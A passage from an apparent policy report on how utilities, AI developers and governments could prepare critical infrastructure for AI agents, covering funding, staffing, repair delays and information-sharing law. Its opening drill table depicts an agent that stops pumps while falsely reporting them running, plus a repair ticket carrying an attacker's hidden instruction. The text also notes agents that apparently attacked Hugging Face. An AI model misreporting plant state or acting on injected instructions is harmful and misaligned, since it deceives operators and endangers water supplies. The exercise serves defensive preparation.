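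The simulated tank holds 1,000 cubic metres at 02:00 and loses 150 an hour, so it reaches the firefighting reserve at 04:40.

| Time | Event | The players pass if |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent has stopped the pumps but reports that they are running | By 02:15 the engineer has asked for a reading from an independent gauge |
| 02:20 | Records link the stop command to the agent's login | By 02:30 the agent can't send commands, and staff logins still work |
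| 02:40 | Ordinary level control fails because its sensor has stuck | By 04:00 the crew has reached the station and shown the manual start on a disconnected panel |
| 03:00 | A second utility reports the same fault to the ISAC | By 03:30 the vendor and the developer have answered; by 04:00 the ISAC has warned other customers |
| 04:15 | The vendor offers to switch the agent back on, but a repair ticket it reads still contains an attacker's hidden instruction | The utility refuses until someone has found the cause |
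| 05:00 | The controller asks for the evidence and the official notice | By 05:30 the utility has produced logs the agent couldn't alter and a notice that separates facts from guesses |

The utility fails the exercise if the simulated tank falls below 600 cubic metres, however well the calls went. The developer passes its own test if the person on call can identify the model version and stop one customer's agent without stopping everyone's.

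The utility should repeat the exercise after a major change of model or staff, and vary the cause of the fault. In one version, the cause should be a jammed valve rather than the agent. Otherwise the engineers may learn to blame the agent every time, and lose time in a real incident when the fault is somewhere else.

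## What stops operators, AI companies and governments from preparing together?

Most of the measures that would prepare an operator for AI agents are well known, and some are cheap, such as a float switch, a printed valve map and a tested phone number. Operators still put this work off because they have nobody to do it, can't stop the plant or may not recover the cost. Working with others is also difficult because lawyers worry about what a company reveals when it shares a warning, and much of the benefit of preparation goes to people who didn't pay for it.

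### Paying to prevent an outage

A power company with a local monopoly usually can't raise its rates just because its costs have gone up. A public commission approves its rates, typically after a formal case in which the company explains what it needs to spend. If a new risk appears between cases, the company pays for the extra work out of its profits until the next decision, and the commission may then reject part of the cost.

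Suppose a grid company needs $1 million a year for engineers to test and supervise AI agents, and its next rate decision is two years away. Starting now would cost its shareholders $2 million that they may never recover, while waiting would cost them nothing unless an agent causes trouble in the meantime. Rate rules also tend to favour equipment over people, because a utility typically earns a return on equipment but only recovers what it spends on wages. Preparing for agents takes a lot of tests, drills and reviews, and most of their cost is wages.

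OpenAI ran into these limits when it offered its security tools to power companies. In *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, Mak (2026) reported for Politico that the company hosted the security chiefs of a dozen large utilities in July. On 9 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed its Daybreak service with executives from Duke Energy, Exelon and other power companies. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, said utilities were different from big banks because "they cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology".

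McCarrick's company wants utilities as customers, and the power companies named in the article did not respond to Politico, so his remark doesn't show how much work they have delayed. But Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, also said in May that "we put a lot of these things off" and that neither government nor industry had invested enough in security, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*.

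In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees rates for transmitting electricity between states, loosened its rules to let utilities recover some voluntary cybersecurity spending over several years and earn a return on the unrecovered part. The change doesn't apply to the local rates that state commissions set, or to water. A state commission could approve a fixed yearly sum for preparedness in advance, but its staff would have to judge whether an AI monitoring contract is worth the money. Customers would pay for any mistake through their bills, but they also bear much of the harm from waiting, because they lose power if a neglected system fails.

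Free credits postpone the rate problem, but OpenAI intends its $1 billion for Daybreak to last six months. A utility that builds its checks around the tools may have to start paying for them well before its next rate decision.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that Congress also fund important non-profits to diagnose and fix security weaknesses. These could include hospitals and rural electricity cooperatives, which have no shareholders to absorb the cost. But Congress decides on such funding year by year, while an industrial controller may need fixes for 15 years.

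### Operators with nobody to do the work

A security engineer might cost $150,000 a year. That is 75 cents per household for a city utility serving 200,000 households but $750 per household for a village system serving 200, so the village doesn't hire one.

Access to a powerful model doesn't solve this problem. Summer Craze Fowler, an adviser quoted in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), notes that AI models behave unpredictably and need fixed controls around them. "Who is building that at a local water company?" she asks. According to Broadband Breakfast, the shortage is worst among rural and small telecoms providers. Jay Harmon, who runs the consultancy BorderHawk, warned that AI can endanger such a company from outside by speeding up the discovery and exploitation of its weaknesses.

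Figures on how many small operators could check an AI model's findings are scarce, but EPA inspections of water systems give a rough indication. In May 2024, the EPA announced that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic federal requirements on risk assessments and emergency plans. The EPA didn't choose those systems at random, and the requirements apply only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the figure leaves out the smallest ones, which have the fewest staff. Even so, writing an emergency plan is much easier than deciding whether a model has found a real flaw in a pump controller.

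GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which draws on interviews and a meeting of experts, lists cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems among the obstacles for defenders.

More powerful tools give people more to check. If a model scans a rural hospital's systems overnight and flags 200 possible weaknesses, a technician who can spare five hours a week would need 40 weeks to check them at an hour each, not counting the time to install fixes. IANS recommends AI tools that rank weaknesses as a realistic first use of free model access. Ranking would help the technician decide which weaknesses to check first, but a person still has to confirm the most serious ones before anyone changes a system that patients depend on.

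A shared regional team could do much of this checking once. If ten such hospitals each had 200 findings, 150 of them about products that all ten use, they would need 2,000 hours working separately. A shared team would need 650 hours, because it would check the 150 common findings only once and the other 50 at each hospital. Fowler proposes something similar on a larger scale, with a trained "AI Defense Corps" and subsidised tools. OpenAI's pilot with the MS-ISAC tests part of the idea.

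Sharing a team has its own weaknesses. Somebody still has to visit each site, find a safe moment and install the fix. A team 200 kilometres away also doesn't know the equipment's quirks, such as which old valve sticks. If the team can log in to all ten hospitals, an intruder who takes over its account can too. The team should therefore have access to only one site at a time, and only while it is working on that site, although this slows its work.

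CISA would be an obvious organisation to support such teams, but workforce reductions have affected roughly a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). CISA's 2030 strategy, published on 26 October, gives priority to the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage. A village waterworks is unlikely to qualify, so it should probably expect less help. The agency has 60 days to start reviewing its services and 180 days to produce a plan for carrying out the strategy, so the plan may not appear until late April 2027. CISA has not identified the services it will cut.

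Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the software weaknesses in its public records. He attributed both changes to cuts in staff and money. A large bank can buy the missing detail from a security company, but a small utility that relies on the free records has to work out for itself whether a new weakness affects its pumps.

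In November, House Republicans introduced a bill for a pilot programme that would bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities and private companies (Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The programme would improve the agency's advice but would not give small operators more staff to act on it.

### Repairs that wait for a planned outage

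Federal offices can fix security weaknesses quickly because they can usually restart their computers. In June 2026 CISA gave civilian agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous ones, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The table compares that deadline with the other recorded times, of which only the second row is a measured average.

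| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| A federal agency fixes its most dangerous weaknesses | 3 days, under the strictest deadline |
| An open-source maintainer writes a fix for a serious weakness | About two weeks on average, by Anthropic's account |
| The finder of a weakness publishes the details | Usually 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix |
| A substation or power station installs an available fix | Sometimes months or years, according to POWER |
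| An operator replaces a controller | Commonly 10 to 15 years |

If a manufacturer takes two months to test a fix, a regulator takes three to approve it and a power station then waits seven for an outage, the station installs the fix a year after the manufacturer wrote it. In that year, an AI developer that releases a model every four months will release three more, each of which may find further weaknesses.

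Delays of this kind can produce a backlog that never clears. Suppose three new models come out each year, and each reveals six weaknesses that staff can fix only while their station is shut down. If the one planned outage a year leaves time for 10 of those 18 fixes, the backlog grows by 8 every year. A second outage would clear it, but the station would lose income and its customers would depend on reserves.

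Attackers improve in the meantime. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in the year it takes for the fix to arrive. The estimate comes from tests on simulated networks, so it doesn't mean that the station is six times as likely to suffer an attack.

Experts outside the industry also consider speed a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts between April and July 2026. They named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to confronting AI-driven threats, Cybersecurity Dive reports. These experts know government better than they know power stations, so their answers are better evidence about how slowly institutions respond than about repairs.

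Operators can take temporary precautions to protect systems whose weaknesses they can't fix yet. They can disconnect a controller from the internet without updating its software, and IANS recommends taking plant systems off public networks before buying new tools. But isolation shuts out the vendor's engineers, who may need remote access to keep the equipment running. A regulator could agree in advance that some changes, such as deleting an unused login, don't require full reapproval, but it would then have to take responsibility if a change it had classed as harmless stopped a turbine.

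Andersen wants operators and agencies to put more effort into recovery, since they can't prevent every intrusion. They would write joint action plans for restoring services quickly, MeriTalk reports. This makes sense for a station with a permanent backlog, but less so for a hospital or a chemical plant, where the first hour of a failure may do most of the harm.

Rules take even longer to change than equipment. Congress decided what operators should report when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, when agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face barely existed. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule that puts the act into effect, and the White House has been reviewing the text since 1 October 2026. The rule is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

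### What a company risks by sharing a warning

An operator that finds a hostile agent in its network could help others by warning them at once. But its lawyers will worry that customers might use the warning in a lawsuit, a journalist might obtain it through a freedom-of-information request, or a regulator might treat it as an admission that the company had broken a rule. And if two grid companies tell each other that a vendor's agent is unsafe and both stop buying it, the vendor may accuse them of breaking antitrust law by organising a boycott.

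The company that shares information takes all of these risks, while most of the benefit goes to those it warns. Congress addressed this imbalance in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act exempts shared information from freedom-of-information requests and bars its use against the company in regulatory proceedings, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Companies that share through designated DHS channels get stronger protection against lawsuits. The act also provides antitrust protection and covers warnings that companies send to each other.

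Congress has let the act lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, Bureaucracy Times reports. A stopgap spending bill now extends it until 11 December 2026, so whether the protections continue depends on negotiations over the whole federal budget. In early December, Congress still hadn't agreed on overall spending (Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*).

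A longer renewal has support in both parties. The House put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations, including groups for energy companies and water utilities, urged Congress on 1 November to keep it. The Senate has not begun debating its own version. A vote to start failed by 50 to 46 in July, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

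Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, is a separate obstacle. He will accept a long renewal only if it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call reports that he objects to the agency's past contacts with those companies. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the act with the agency, since both are called CISA.

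Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in how much companies share, although the legal uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or doing more. His evidence is useful because his members would notice a sharp fall, but they already share information and have lawyers who know the arrangements. Preparing for AI agents depends on new relationships, such as between a water utility and an AI developer that have never exchanged a warning, and legal uncertainty is most likely to prevent these.

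The act also predates generative AI, and GAO's experts said this makes AI-specific threats hard to report, according to Bureaucracy Times. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need, but he would like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The House version would define AI and require the government to maintain a way of sharing threat information in real time.

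A cautious lawyer could doubt whether the act protects a report about a near-miss involving an operator's own agent, because there may be no attacker or intrusion. For example, a pump agent might recommend emptying a tank and an engineer might refuse. Congress could settle the question with one sentence about unsafe behaviour by AI systems. But with broader immunity, a vendor might report a fault mainly to keep it from regulators.

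Companies also lost the usual protection for their meetings with officials. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) was mainly a set of procedures and legal protections that let about a dozen federal departments and agencies meet regularly with infrastructure companies. The homeland security secretary had not renewed it by March 2025, according to HS Today's *Building on What Works*. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA introduced a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026, with four types of council and an initial term of two years. An operator shouldn't assume that the old protections apply to the new councils, and should get written confirmation before it describes an unrepaired weakness in front of its competitors and its regulator.

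Governments can also make reporting compulsory. The proposed CIRCIA rule would require operators to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. A company that must report doesn't have to decide whether sharing is wise. But the rule generally exempts small businesses, and it covers incidents in which somebody or something jeopardises a system "without lawful authority". An incident caused by a utility's own agent using its permissions badly may fall outside that definition.

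One of the November bills would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board couldn't issue rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, so operators and developers would have less reason to hide evidence from it. It could open an investigation only after a majority vote and only once serious harm had occurred, so it would help people learn from a disaster but wouldn't help warn them of a new one.

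### When other people get the benefit

An operator's board can see an agent's savings in this year's accounts, but not the outages that were avoided. This helps explain why monitoring lags behind adoption, as the head of Dragos complains.

Even a board that estimates the risk correctly may spend too little on reducing it, because it counts only the company's own losses. Suppose a waterworks has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a failure that would cost the company $2 million and its town $20 million. A backup control system would halve that chance and cost $200,000 a year. The company would lose money on the system, because it would save only $50,000 a year on average, even though the town would save $500,000.

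A rate commission could correct this by counting the town's losses when it decides whether spending is reasonable. A law could also make the company compensate customers for outages. Either method needs an estimate of the risk, and nobody has enough experience with agents to say whether it is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000.

AI developers have a different incentive, because their safety programmes also win customers. OpenAI's discussions with power companies began on 20 July 2026, the day it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. By September, Altman was offering the power companies OpenAI's security services as one answer to the danger of autonomous hacking. This isn't improper, and OpenAI might offer much less without a commercial motive. But the motive affects what operators receive, because a developer benefits from offering access to its models and has little to gain from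 paying for a manual switch, a spare controller or a night engineer.

The open letter of August 2026 drew criticism for the same reason. Its 116 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread" in the coming months and that hospitals and water treatment plants were at risk. They asked for advanced AI for operators, new defensive tools, faster repairs, and more coordination and money from governments.

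IANS reports that the letter contained no financial commitments from the companies that signed it. Wolfgang Goerlich, another of the firm's advisers, noted that no hospital or water utility had signed, and argued that the people at risk need to help design the response. Fowler wanted companies to stop writing open letters and build solutions.

These criticisms of the letter are fair, but they don't apply to everything its signatories did. OpenAI's Daybreak subsidy and Anthropic's programme with industrial suppliers followed within two months, though most of the money came as credit for the donor's own products. The letter's requests might also have been different if operators had signed it. A small water utility would probably have asked for staff, spare parts and help with its oldest equipment before a frontier model.

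Large operators have formed their own group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its nearly 50 member companies come from communications, energy, finance, IT, transport and water, and include Duke Energy and Southern California Edison. According to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*, the alliance aims to find weaknesses its members share and work out how their sectors depend on each other. In November the chief executives of companies in six more sectors, including healthcare and chemicals, joined, and the alliance published guidance on AI threats for executives and technical staff (Business News This Week).

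Such a group can reduce the problem of shared benefits. A bank that can't operate without electricity has a reason to help the power company prepare, and if both are members, each gets back some of what it contributes. The alliance says it expects to add companies "small and large". But a village waterworks has little to offer a national bank, so it will probably benefit only if members pass on what they learn, for instance through the information-sharing centres.

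Governments rely heavily on AI companies for technical knowledge, which may make it harder for them to represent the people these bargains leave out. The experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey worried that this dependence could lead to regulatory capture, in which an official body comes to serve the industry it should supervise. They also thought the US government lacked the means to verify what leading AI developers claim. Bringing specialists into CISA would help with verification, but those on loan from AI companies would have a conflict of interest, so laboratory and university staff would be better suited to the work.

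Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that experts at a panel on 1 December again called for AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more closely. The panel included representatives of OpenAI and Comcast. Both sides are evidently willing to talk, so the harder part is agreeing on who does the work and who pays.

### What each remedy would leave unsolved

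Each of the main remedies would ease one or two of these obstacles and leave the others in place.

| Remedy | What it would ease | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Cost, especially for operators without shareholders | The wait for outages, legal fears, and the shortage of staff if the money buys only software |
| Shared regional services | The shortage of specialists and the cost of checking findings | The wait for outages, work on site, and the question of who pays each year |
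| Legal protection | Fear of lawsuits, disclosure and antitrust claims | Cost, staff, outages, and a company's lack of interest in helping others |
| Mandates | Weak incentives, and doubts about whether a commission will approve the cost | The staff shortage and the wait for outages |
| Slower release | Pressure on operators to repair before attackers have a new model | Cost, staff, legal fears, and models from developers that don't wait |

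The main advantage of a subsidy is that it is quick to arrange. It works best when the operator can choose what to buy. Anthropic's offer of up to $100,000 in credits would pay for a lot of scanning at a town utility, but the utility could use the same sum in cash to replace default passwords, add local gauges and pay neighbouring staff to join drills. Donors prefer credits because they cost less to provide than their list price and introduce new customers to the product. A government grant doesn't have that bias, but it usually requires an application that a utility with three employees has no time to complete.

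Mandates work better for large operators than for small ones. A commission will find it hard to reject spending that the law requires, so a duty to prepare can also solve the problem of cost recovery. For small operators, the cost itself can be an obstacle. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, objecting to how the agency had imposed the requirement and to its cost for small systems, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

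CIRCIA and the EU's NIS2 Directive largely exempt small operators, which avoids that conflict but leaves those operators' customers unprotected. A mandate could instead give small operators a short list of duties and a regional team to do most of the work. Regulators would also need to coordinate their demands. Several of GAO's experts named fragmented regulation as a major difficulty, and an operator that has to report one incident on three different forms has less time to deal with the incident.

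Renewing the 2015 law would cost the government very little and remove one reason to hesitate before sharing information. But it shouldn't be the top priority, because Daniel's experience suggests that established partners keep sharing even when the future is uncertain, and warnings don't help operators that have no engineer to read them.

Slower release is the only remedy on the list that AI developers can carry out alone. They would immediately lose sales, and a developer that waits may lose customers to competitors. A year's delay would cover many planned outages, but AISI has found that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, so attackers might have a comparable model before its release. A delay of a few weeks is easier to justify but, like the 30-day government review, leaves time only for warnings and temporary precautions.

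For a village waterworks, the best use of limited money is probably a shared regional team with several years of guaranteed funding. The team could install basic protections first, make precautionary changes when a warning arrives and run the drills that nobody on site has time to organise. A large grid company can hire its own specialists, so it would gain more from a clear duty to prepare and a commission that approves the cost. Both would still have to wait for an outage to repair much of their equipment.
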